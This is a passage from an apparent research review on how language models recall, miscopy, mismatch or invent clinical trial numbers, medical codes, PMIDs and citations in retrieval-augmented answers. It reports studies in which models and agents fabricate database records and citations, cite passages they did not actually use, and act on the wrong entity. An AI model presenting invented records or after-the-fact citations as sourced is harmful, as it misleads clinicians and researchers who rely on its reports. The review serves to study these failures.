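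$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here *f* is the share of names that activate the feature. They did the same in reverse to find features for known names.

The best features worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training ended.

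Next, the researchers added a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden states of instruction-tuned models as the models responded to questions about unknown subjects. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every time when they added the unknown-name feature, and slightly less often than usual when they added the known-name feature. In one case, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer once the researchers added the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

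The features also affect recall. When Gemma recalls a fact about a subject, attention heads in early layers gather the name into its last token, and heads in later layers extract the fact from there. The later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that attention, even for known names.

### Whether models normally rely on these features

To get these effects, Ferrando and colleagues made changes about twice as large as the hidden state itself. A change of that size might force a model to decline in a way that it never does on its own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore retested the features in Gemma 2 2B at the values they take on ordinary questions. They paired a question about an unknown subject with a similar one about a known subject, then copied the feature's value from the first to the second.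 If *A* is the rate at which the model declines, their measure is

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A_{\text{known, copied value}} - A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}} - A_{\text{known}}}$$

A result of 1 would mean that the feature's ordinary value accounts for the whole difference between known and unknown names. For both published features, the copied value accounted for only a small fraction of that difference. The unknown-name feature made the model decline much more often only when the researchers pushed it beyond its natural range. The same kind of test did detect an effect for a different direction linked to refusing instructions, so the test isn't too weak to find anything.

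These features are therefore good signs that a model recognizes a name, but other components probably also affect whether it answers. Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names. Copying it had a strong effect in Llama-3.1-8B and a weak one in Gemma.

In another of their tests, Gemma answered more accurately when the question used a subject's common name than when it used a rare alias. Copying the known-name feature's value into the alias question did not raise accuracy to the same level. How much a model recalls can thus depend on which name the user types. A model might recall LARKMOOR's patient count when given that name but not when given only the drug company's internal code for the trial.

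### A familiar name with missing facts

A name can be familiar to a model that hasn't learned the fact the user wants. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote an "I can't answer" response are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of its known-name features were active, and weakening them made it decline to answer. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher without any intervention. These experiments also needed changes that were large compared with the features' usual activation, so Che and Li's objection may apply to them.

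The same thing could happen with a trial. If a model often saw LARKMOOR's name in training but never its hazard ratio, the familiar name could make the model more likely to answer, and it would then give a figure that is plausible for the topic. A passage that mentions LARKMOOR repeatedly without giving the ratio might strengthen this effect, but that is a guess, because none of these experiments put passages in the prompt.

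Models with similar knowledge can also differ greatly in how readily they invent answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about named subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a response that matched the subject's description 38.8% of the time. Llama declined to answer 31.2% of the questions and answered 30.0% falsely, while Gemma declined only about 2.5% and answered 58.7% falsely.

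*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that making models decline whenever a name is unfamiliar leads to more refusals on rarely mentioned subjects. In RAG, those are often the subjects for which users most need the documents.

### Cancer trials with the evidence removed or reversed

Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, measured how well a model can identify a trial's result from its title or DOI alone. Three commercial models had to judge whether each of 250 randomized cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, the outcome the trial was mainly designed to measure, and answer with one word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". Of these trials, 146 were positive, so a model that always answered "POSITIVE" would be right 58.4% of the time.

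Each model saw every trial in five versions. For two of them, Windisch reversed the abstract's statement about the primary endpoint and changed as little else as possible. In those versions, the reversed result counts as the correct answer. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals:

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% (94–99) | 96% (94–99) | 97% (95–99) |
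| Title only | 82% (78–87) | 88% (84–92) | 79% (74–84) |
| DOI only | 67% (61–73) | 63% (57–69) | 63% (57–69) |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 99% (98–100) | 98% (96–100) | 96% (94–99) |
| Result reversed, original DOI added | 99% (97–100) | 97% (94–99) | 95% (92–98) |

The results with the DOI alone are weak evidence of memory. Only GPT-5.2's interval is entirely above 58.4%. Even its lead of about 9 points might not come from remembering particular trials, because a DOI can reveal the publisher, journal and year, and some journals publish more positive trials than others. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same publisher code and year, to tell the two explanations apart.

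Titles contain more information, and some state the result, but Windisch had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles when reversing the results. A model that got those 13 trials right and did no better than the 58.4% baseline on the others would score about 61%, far below the 79% to 88% that the models achieved. The models must have picked up weaker clues, such as the type of treatment, or recognized some of the trials. This experiment can't separate those possibilities.

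When the abstract stated the reversed result, the models almost always followed it. Adding the original DOI lowered Gemini's and Claude's accuracy by about one point each, or two or three trials. Windisch interprets this as a sign that identifiers occasionally interfere with the models' reading of the text. But the drops are small compared with the intervals, and each model ran at its default settings with no fixed random seed, so the drops could easily be due to chance.

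These models followed the text far more reliably than most models in earlier tests of passages that contradict a model's memory. They are newer than many of the earlier models, but the design also made the task easier. Windisch did not first select trials whose results the models could give from memory, so in many cases there may have been no memory to conflict with the abstract. The edited abstracts also stated the result plainly, in both the results and the conclusions. Each prompt contained only the right abstract, whereas a RAG system has to search for its text and may also retrieve a passage about FENWICK.

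### Recognizing a trial from its design

The reverse test is to describe a trial without its identifier and see whether the model can supply it. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, did this in October 2026 with 675 phase 3 cancer trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. Each prompt listed design details such as the disease, treatments, main outcome measures and eligibility rules, but omitted the registry number, title and number of patients. It asked whether the model recognized the trial and, if so, for its name, registry number and outcome, which here means only whether the trial ran to completion or stopped early.

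| Model | Trials it reported recognizing | Exact registry number | Remembered outcomes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 604 | 468 (69%) | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 616 | 426 (63%) | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 671 | 313 (46%) | 72% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 615 | 289 (43%) | 82% |

No model could correctly guess an eight-digit number this often, so these numbers came from memory. The models' reports of recognizing a trial were a poor guide to whether they could give its number. DeepSeek reported recognizing nearly every trial but did not give the right number for more than half of those.

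The models' memory of outcomes was also less reliable than their memory of numbers might suggest, and a model can evidently recognize a trial but misremember how it ended. Of the trials that Claude remembered as having stopped early, 30% had run to completion. For DeepSeek, the figure was 53%.

Fezzi also gave models only a trial's registry number and title, invited them to use what they remembered, and asked for the probability that the trial had run to completion. In random pairs of one completed and one stopped trial, Claude gave the completed trial the higher probability 88.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the design details instead of the number and title, the figure was 89.9%. For each of the other three models, the two figures were also within two percentage points of each other.

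A registry number and title were therefore about as useful to the models as a page of design details. This doesn't isolate the effect of the number, because a trial's title often mentions the disease and the treatment. Claude still reached 87.0% when the prompt contained only the disease and the treatment.

It is less clear how much of this success came from remembered outcomes. Every model scored 14 to 24 points lower on 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. A lack of remembered outcomes would explain the drop, but these trials may also have been harder to predict.

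Comparing models with different training cutoffs gives a better test. If Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 came mainly from memory, it should be largest on trials that finished between the two models' cutoffs, since only Claude's training data could include those outcomes. Its lead was 1 point on those trials and 24 points on trials that finished after both cutoffs. The 24-point lead is very uncertain because the second group had only 43 trials, 9 of which had stopped early. The exact registry numbers are much stronger evidence of memory than the forecasts.

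### What a correct identifier proves

Even if a passage states a trial's registry number and the answer repeats it, the model may have recalled the number from memory rather than copied it. Fezzi's results show that this is a practical problem, at least for phase 3 cancer trials with published results. Smaller or more obscure trials may be harder to recognize.

Deleting the whole retrieved passage can hide the model's recall of a number, because the passage's description of the trial's design may have triggered that recall. Deleting only the number leaves the description in place and avoids this problem.

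Other changes to the passage can show more directly that a model is borrowing:

| Registry number in the passage | Informative answer | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, with the description kept | The real number, which the model must have recalled | Doesn't show what the model does when the number is there |
| Altered in several digits | The altered number, which it must have borrowed | The model may treat a contradiction differently from agreement |
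| Invented, for an invented trial | The invented number, which it must have borrowed | Nothing in memory competes with the passage, so real trials may give different results |
| Real, for a trial registered after training ended | The real number, which it must have borrowed | Training cutoffs are approximate, and some companies don't publish them |

For the last of these tests, the relevant date is when the trial was registered, because a registry assigns a number when the trial's record first appears, which can be years before any results. Among the trials whose results went online in 2025 or later, Fezzi's four models still gave the exact number for 36% to 66%. A researcher who picked trials by results date would therefore include many whose numbers the models had already memorized.

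Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, built a model that writes realistic abstracts of hypothetical trials, and had GPT-4o try to tell these from real ones. They worried that GPT-4o might have memorized registry numbers along with study details, which would let it check whether a number matched its abstract. As a precaution, they replaced every registry number in both the real and the generated abstracts with "[redacted]", using search patterns for 19 registries around the world.

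Ondov and colleagues did not report how much difference the redaction made. Hiding the identifier removes one cue, but a model may still recognize the study. Fezzi's models identified many trials with no number or title in the prompt. GPT-4o may have recognized fewer, because it is older than those models and was given abstracts instead of registry records.

### Names that the model has never seen

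Recognizing a name may encourage a model to answer, but models often answer even when the name is unfamiliar. Windisch cites a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues in which models often elaborated on fabricated details in clinical prompts, even when the researchers tried to prevent it.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested this with 100 orthodontics questions. They gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, without any passages. In 45 of the questions, they included something they had invented, such as a bracket system, treatment protocol or trial, so any substantial description of it would be unsupported.

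The five models gave 225 responses to those 45 questions. At least 98, or 44%, described a nonexistent appliance or device at length without expressing doubt. The true rate of elaboration is probably higher, since this count leaves out responses about made-up protocols, people and studies. However, Allaf and Ozcan detected these responses with a rule based on length and the absence of hedging phrases, which could misclassify some. They also wrote the questions to mislead, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

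A false detail can also reach the model through a document. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, on a later study with Omar as first author, gives the example of a made-up recommendation in a hospital discharge note. A model can repeat the recommendation as if it were standard care, which is borrowing, but adding a dose that the note didn't mention would be elaboration.

One reason why an unfamiliar name may not be enough to stop a model is that the rest of the question still calls for an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this kind of pressure in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the information needed. Just before the model wrote its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for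 one that would begin a refusal:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refuse}}$$

A positive value means that the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. Values were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that they should decline. But on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a value of zero or more, ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma.

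Nguyen and colleagues then split the value into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. Components that push the model toward answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that push it toward declining, and the later components were often too weak to reverse the result. For one unanswerable question, the value was still +3.25 after the later components acted, so Qwen 3.5 4B answered.

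The researchers did not test made-up names separately, but the same pattern could explain why models elaborate on them. A question about the hazard ratio of an invented lung cancer trial has the same form as one about a real trial, except that the name is unfamiliar. Using an invented trial rules out recall of its results, but the model can still make them up.

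## How numbers and identifiers are miscopied, mismatched or invented

A model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related ones, but LARKMOOR's drug, patients and results don't determine the eight digits of its registry number. The model has to copy the number from a passage or recall it from training, as Fezzi's models did for many real cancer trials. If it can do neither and still gives a number, it has made that number up, and most wrong numbers look as plausible as the right one.

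Wrong digits are also hard to notice. A reader who sees "Denmrak" will understand Denmark, but one who sees a hazard ratio of 0.71 instead of 0.74 has no reason to doubt it. In an identifier, one wrong digit makes the whole number false. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a number of *n* digits right with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

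If a model copied each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 92% of eight-digit numbers and 83% of 18-digit numbers right. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a longer number still gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

A number in an answer about LARKMOOR can be wrong in at least four ways:

| Failure | In the passages | In the answer | Does the answer's number appear in the passages? |
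|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | No registry number | A registry number that belongs to no trial | No |
| Miscopying | 412 patients | 421 patients | No |
| Miscalculation | A hazard ratio of 0.74 | A 36% lower death rate | No, but neither does the correct 26% |
| Mismatching | FENWICK's hazard ratio of 0.81 | 0.81 as LARKMOOR's hazard ratio | Yes |

A wrong number alone may not be enough to tell whether the model miscopied it or invented it. If the passage contains 412 and the model answers 421, it could have scrambled the digits or guessed. Changing the number in the passage to 398 would help to tell these apart. If the answer became 389, the model would be reading the number and scrambling it, but if it stayed at 421, the number probably came from somewhere other than the passage.

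### Invented medical codes

Hospitals label diseases, findings and procedures with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Each code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a program can reject most made-up codes without looking them up. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to measure how often three models invent codes.

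The models had to find medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries and assign each its SNOMED code. In three versions of the task, they did this without retrieval. In the fourth, a search returned the five SNOMED terms with names most similar to each phrase, and the model chose among them. The table gives the share of distinct codes that broke SNOMED's format rules. It also gives precision, the share of a model's labels that matched the reference labels, for the most comparable version without retrieval.

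| Model | Invalid codes, no retrieval | Invalid codes, with retrieval | Precision, no retrieval | Precision, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% to 36.9% | 0.00% | 72.3% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.8% to 41.6% | 0.02% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.1% to 54.5% | 0.02% | 72.2% | 19.6% |

These rates count each distinct code once, no matter how often a model wrote it. When repeats are counted, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes the models wrote from memory did not exist in the current US edition.

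According to the paper's tables, between 96% and 99% of the nonexistent codes had a wrong check digit or another format error, although its conclusion gives the share as about a third. If the models had written random digits, about one code in ten would have had the right check digit by chance. Fewer did, possibly because many of the codes were slightly altered versions of real ones. Changing any single digit of a real code makes the check digit wrong. GPT-5.2 also wrote codes from other vocabularies, which would fail these checks too.

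The models invented more codes when the researchers gave them the exact phrases to label than when the models chose the phrases themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of distinct codes that did not exist rose from 34.5% to 52.5%. A model that chooses its own phrases can skip one whose code it doesn't know, which may explain the difference. Short abbreviations for blood tests led to invented codes most often.

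Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but many of the real codes the models chose did not match the reference labels. The search compared only names and returned five candidates, so the right code may often have been missing. Born and colleagues did not tune these settings. Retrieval raised a different accuracy score, which weights rare and common concepts equally, from 5–9% to 12–15%. The reference labels came partly from the researchers' own commercial product, which makes the accuracy scores less reliable but doesn't affect the finding about invented codes.

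Checking that a code exists would also miss most of the errors that models make from memory. When the researchers supplied the phrases, 14% to 19% of the codes did not exist, and another 41% to 56% were real but did not match the reference label.

### PubMed numbers that belong to other articles

PubMed, an index of medical research, gives each article a number called a PMID. It has issued tens of millions of these numbers, largely in sequence, so a made-up PMID usually belongs to a real article about something else.

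Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, looked up the PMIDs that models gave in answers about 36 clinical scenarios. The scenarios concerned three pairs of neuromuscular diseases that doctors can easily confuse. When the prompt did not ask for citations, four models gave only two PMIDs between them, both for unrelated articles. The researchers then told three models to cite a PMID for every clinical claim:

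| Model | Different PMIDs given | Article on a neuromuscular disease | Article in another field | No such article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

Random numbers would rarely lead to articles on neuromuscular diseases, so the models probably recalled some of these PMIDs. But the researchers counted an article as relevant if its title contained one of 30 disease terms, and such a title doesn't show that the article supports the claim. A program that checked only whether each PMID exists would catch fewer than one in ten of the wrong ones.

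The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with two kinds of retrieval. When the prompt contained passages from medical references and PubMed abstracts, the answers contained no verifiable citations. When the prompt contained facts from a database that listed a PMID beside each fact, the model cited 203 PMIDs, all real and on neuromuscular diseases.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of their database, which links diseases, symptoms and treatments in a graph. However, they also left the PMIDs out of the plain passages, so the model had no numbers to copy. Adding a PMID to each passage would show whether the graph itself matters. Retrieving a relevant article does not give the model the article's identifier unless the identifier is in the prompt.

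An answer can give a correct identifier and still get a number wrong. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to compare 200 claims from the database-backed answers with the abstracts they cited. In one case, the answer gave an antibody's prevalence as 6%, but the cited article reported 4.2%.

### An invented database record

A model can also invent a record after searching for one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, tested systems on 3,772 questions about drugs. For 917 of them, the correct answer was that the database had no such data.

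One of these questions was about what ChEMBL, a database of laboratory results, contains on the heart drug amiodarone and a protein called EGFR. ChEMBL has no results for this pair. Biomni, an AI agent with access to biomedical databases, answered that amiodarone halves EGFR's activity at a concentration of 10 micromolar, a measure called the IC50. It also named a type of cell and cited record number 60162, which does not exist. The unit was right for this kind of measurement, the value was plausible, and researchers do use those cells to study EGFR.

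Access to databases did not reliably prevent such answers. For the questions without data, a judge model scored responses on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.48 without tools, while three agents with tools scored 0.28, 0.53 and 0.67. The agents used the smaller GPT-5 mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

DrugClaw, the researchers' own system, also used GPT-5 mini, but its two versions scored 0.96 and 0.97. It is instructed to decline when its searches find too little evidence, and it answered "I don't know" to the amiodarone question. An empty search result can prevent an invented answer only if the system then declines to answer.

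DrugClaw's lead is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The researchers wrote the questions from databases that DrugClaw searches. They also left out answers for which the judge's verdict was unreadable. Across the whole test, this excluded 30% to 50% of DrugClaw's answers, depending on the version and the judge.

### How often models miscopy a number

Recent models seem to copy identifiers very reliably when the prompt contains them. In Born and colleagues' test with retrieval, GPT-5.2 wrote no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model wrote one, or about one in 33,000. SNOMED's check digit catches every single-digit error, so simple miscopying can hardly have been more common than that. None of the 203 PMIDs in Ahmed and colleagues' database-backed answers was wrong in a way that suggests miscopying, though with a sample of that size, the true rate of such errors could still be as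 high as about 1.5%.

Copying may be harder from a typical RAG prompt, which can contain many numbers in long passages, than from the SNOMED prompts, which listed only five candidates for each phrase. The models in *VERITYGATE* may have either miscopied or invented the occasional nonexistent identifiers.

Even perfect copying reproduces any errors in the passages, including small ones like those that models often accepted in ClashEval.

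Calculations raise a different problem because the correct result may not appear in any passage. If a user asks how much LARKMOOR's drug lowered the death rate, the model has to subtract 0.74 from 1 to get 26%. A program that only looks for matching numbers would flag this correct answer. It might also accept the incorrect answer "a 74% reduction" because the digits match those in the passage. To check the answer properly, the program has to identify the calculation and repeat it.

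### How a model links a trial to its numbers

In a mismatch, the model copies the number correctly but attaches it to the wrong trial. To avoid this, it has to keep track of which trial each number in the prompt describes. Researchers call this entity binding and study it with short lists of people or objects and their attributes.

Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), proposed that a model gives each entity and its attribute the same internal tag, which they call a binding ID. If *e* is an entity, *a* is its attribute and *k* is their tag, the model represents them as

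$$Z_E = \Gamma_E(e, k), \qquad Z_A = \Gamma_A(a, k)$$

The two functions Γ combine the content with the tag. When a question mentions the entity, the model looks for the attribute with the same tag. For LARKMOOR, this would work as follows:

1. While processing the passages, the model gives "LARKMOOR" and "0.74" one tag and "FENWICK" and "0.81" another.
2. The question mentions LARKMOOR, which leads the model to the first tag.
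3. The model finds the hazard ratio with that tag and copies 0.74.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea by swapping the positions of two attributes' internal representations. The model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so it was not simply matching places in the text. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that the representations also contain the order in which the entities and attributes appear, and that changing this information changes which ones the model pairs. The tags may therefore partly mean "first", "second" and so on.

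A model that relied only on order would have trouble with long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of finding an answer: the entity's position in the list, the entity's name, and a pointer to the answer's own place in the text. Models need the pointer when the answer appears in the text before the word used in the question. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, because the model processes text from left to right. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to locate "Tim" in an earlier step so that it can retrieve it in a later one.

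The researchers separated the three with a transplant. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the hidden state at the end of the second prompt and put it into the first:

| What the model uses | Information in the transplanted state | Answer in the first prompt |
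|---|---|---|
| Position | The second person in the list | Jam |
| Name | Ann | Ale |
| Pointer | The place of "pie" | Pie |

Across many such prompts, the answers show how much the model relies on each.

### What happens as the list grows

Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 entries and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. At the beginning and end of a list, position largely determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers after a transplant. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions, but most of these came from entries near the predicted position, so the models located the right entry only approximately.

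These percentages describe answers after the researchers had altered the hidden states, so they aren't error rates. The researchers summarized the pattern with a formula for the score of entry *i* in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on *i_P*, the entry indicated by position. Its width *σ* is greater in the middle of the list, so neighboring entries there also score high. The other two terms each raise the score of a single entry, the one indicated by the name (*i_L*) or the pointer (*i_R*). For a small Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all entries as equally likely.

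For example, suppose LARKMOOR is fifth in a list of ten trials, and the position term gives it a hypothetical 3.0 points and each neighboring trial 2.8. If the name adds 2 points to LARKMOOR's score, the model is about nine times as likely to copy its hazard ratio as either neighbor's, compared with only about 1.2 times as likely if the name adds nothing.

When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the entries in the small Gemma model's prompts, the name had less influence. Position also became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first entry.

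Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models eight pairs of words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 2.1% of the time, another model 5.7%, and the other 14 about 32% to 89%. All of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and several are old, so current commercial models would probably do much better on such a short list.

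Some models gave the wrong answer even though their hidden states contained the right pairing. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the pairing from these states. When a model was wrong, the classifier picked the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. In a test with six pairs, the researchers shifted eight models' hidden states toward the classifier's answer whenever it differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 points, although the shift also made some correct answers wrong. A mismatched number therefore doesn't prove that the model's hidden states lacked information about which entity the number described.

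AI agents make similar mistakes when they act on a user's behalf. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), models from every family tested always chose the right tool but sometimes used it on the wrong thing. They emailed the wrong person named Alex, for example, or rescheduled an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself.

A mismatch can also begin in the search. One DrugAudit question was how many nausea reports a US database contains for the drug atenolol. The correct answer was 7,618, but an agent called DeepEvidence gave 5,016,555. According to Wang and colleagues, its query had returned the total for all drugs.

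### Predictions for a prompt with several trials

A RAG prompt about ten trials of similar drugs resembles one of these lists, with each trial linked to its own hazard ratio, patient count and registry number. If models handle the prompt as they handle the lists, mismatches should become more common as the number of trials grows. They should be most common for trials in the middle of the prompt, and the wrong number should often come from a neighboring passage. Contextual entrainment raises the probability of every number in the prompt, so by itself it gives no clear reason to expect more errors from neighboring passages than from others.

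The distance between a trial's name and its results may matter too. A passage might name LARKMOOR in its first sentence, then call it "the study" and give the hazard ratio several sentences later. If the system splits the document between the name and the hazard ratio, the part with the hazard ratio won't contain the name. The model then has to infer from the surrounding text which trial the figure belongs to.

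These predictions go beyond the experiments, which used short, regular sentences. Real passages also provide more clues, such as the drug, the year and the disease. A researcher could test the predictions by writing passages about ten invented trials and asking a model for each trial's hazard ratio, with the passages in many different orders. If the model gave FENWICK's 0.81 instead of LARKMOOR's 0.74 mainly when the two passages were next to each other, position would be a likely cause.

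The researcher could then apply an intervention from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) to a prompt with two trials. This method averages a model's hidden states over many questions about the first entity in a prompt, and does the same for the second. It then subtracts one average and adds the other while the model answers a new question. If this changed the answer from 0.81 to 0.74 with the text unchanged, it would be good evidence that the model had followed the wrong tag.

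### Trial summaries that go beyond the record

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 completed clinical trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, 146 of them on cancer. Each model summarized every trial separately for doctors, patients and insurers, making 1,800 summaries in total. Williams gave the models seven fields from each trial's record, including the number of participants and the results, and instructed them to use only this information and to acknowledge anything missing.

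A small language model then estimated the probability that the record entailed each sentence of a summary. The average was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. A sentence that correctly notes missing information may get a low score because the record doesn't state that the information is missing, so these averages don't show how many sentences were false or invented.

A single annotator also graded 51 outputs from 1 (a clear fault) to 3 (fully faithful). The average grade was 1.55 for unsupported claims, the worst of six categories, and 2.29 for factual accuracy, which covers wrong numbers. Unsupported additions were a more serious problem than incorrect figures, although the accuracy grade doesn't separate miscopied numbers from miscalculated ones. The automatic scores had almost no correlation with the grades for unsupported claims (−0.06), so they are a poor measure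 of how much a model invents.

Williams then added ten related PubMed abstracts to each prompt and told the models to use them only as background, without adding information that was not in the trial record. Across another 1,800 summaries, the average entailment score rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points. These gains are statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but very small.

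The experiment doesn't show whether the abstracts made the model invent less, because nobody graded the new summaries by hand. The abstracts also put other studies' results next to the trial's own, which could have created a new risk of reporting a number from the wrong study. The small rise in the automatic scores suggests that this didn't make the summaries much worse overall, but those scores could easily miss such an error.

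### Letters written from complete information

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) reports much better results on a narrower task. Three models wrote letters for 45 fictional patients, asking US insurers to approve a treatment. The prompt gave the diagnosis and its code, the drug and dose, and the results of earlier treatments. The models copied these details almost perfectly, and the researchers found no invented clinical details in the 135 letters.

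The evidence for that result is limited because the researchers describe a detailed check of only five letters. Even if 45% of all the letters had contained an invented detail, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in five random letters. The evidence for near-perfect copying is stronger because the researchers scored every letter for its codes, drug names and doses.

The two studies also differ in how much information the models had to supply themselves. Writing Awan and Raza's letters mostly required arranging facts already in the prompt. Williams' summaries were meant to help doctors make treatment decisions, which require information on side effects and dosing, but the trial record had no separate fields for either. Trying to write a complete summary could therefore lead a model to add details from memory or make them up. The grading also differed. Williams' annotator marked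 down any claim that went beyond the record, while Awan and Raza's main scoring checked whether the letters included the right content.

Billing codes, which insurers use to process requests, were the one kind of identifier in the prior authorization letters that the prompt apparently did not supply. They appeared in 22 of Claude's 45 letters, 23 of Gemini's and none of GPT-4o's. Awan and Raza counted the codes but do not report whether they were correct. Born and colleagues found many invalid codes when models wrote them from memory, so checking these billing codes against the official lists would test for invention better than checking details that the models only had to copy.

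## Whether a citation shows that the passage was used

Many RAG systems add a number such as [1] after each claim to identify a passage. If an answer reads "LARKMOOR enrolled 412 patients [1]", a reader can open passage 1 and find 412 there. This confirms that the passage supports the claim, but the model could have recalled the figure from training and then cited a passage that agreed.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

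*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make the claim. The survey by Huang and colleagues uses "faithful" more loosely, to mean only that an answer does not depart from the supplied text.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that it is Berlin, and document 2 describes Berlin's nightlife. A model might answer "Berlin" and cite document 1 because it read the answer there. Or it might recall the answer and then look for a document that agrees, which is post-rationalization. The output is the same either way. A model that recalls the answer might even cite document 2, just because it contains the word "Berlin".

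Four combinations are possible in an answer about LARKMOOR, where passage 1 describes LARKMOOR and passage 2 describes FENWICK:

| | The cited passage supports the claim | The cited passage doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the passage | It copies 412 patients from passage 1 and cites passage 1 | It copies FENWICK's 0.81 from passage 2, gives it as LARKMOOR's and cites passage 2 |
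| The model did not use the passage | It recalls 412 patients and cites passage 1 | It recalls Denmark and Portugal and cites passage 1 |

Support checkers can tell only whether a cited passage supports a claim, not whether the model used the passage, and their results don't always agree. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

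### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this in three steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites its documents.
2. The researchers copy a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to another document.
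3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

The experiment used questions from Natural Questions and Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

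The paper's summary describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", but the test measured how often planted words attracted a citation, not how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The 57% comes from the type of document with the highest rate and counts only reruns in which the model repeated the original statement, about two-thirds of the total. The researchers tested only one model, compressed to save memory, and did not measure how often it would have cited the altered documents without the planted words.

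### A reproduction with a control

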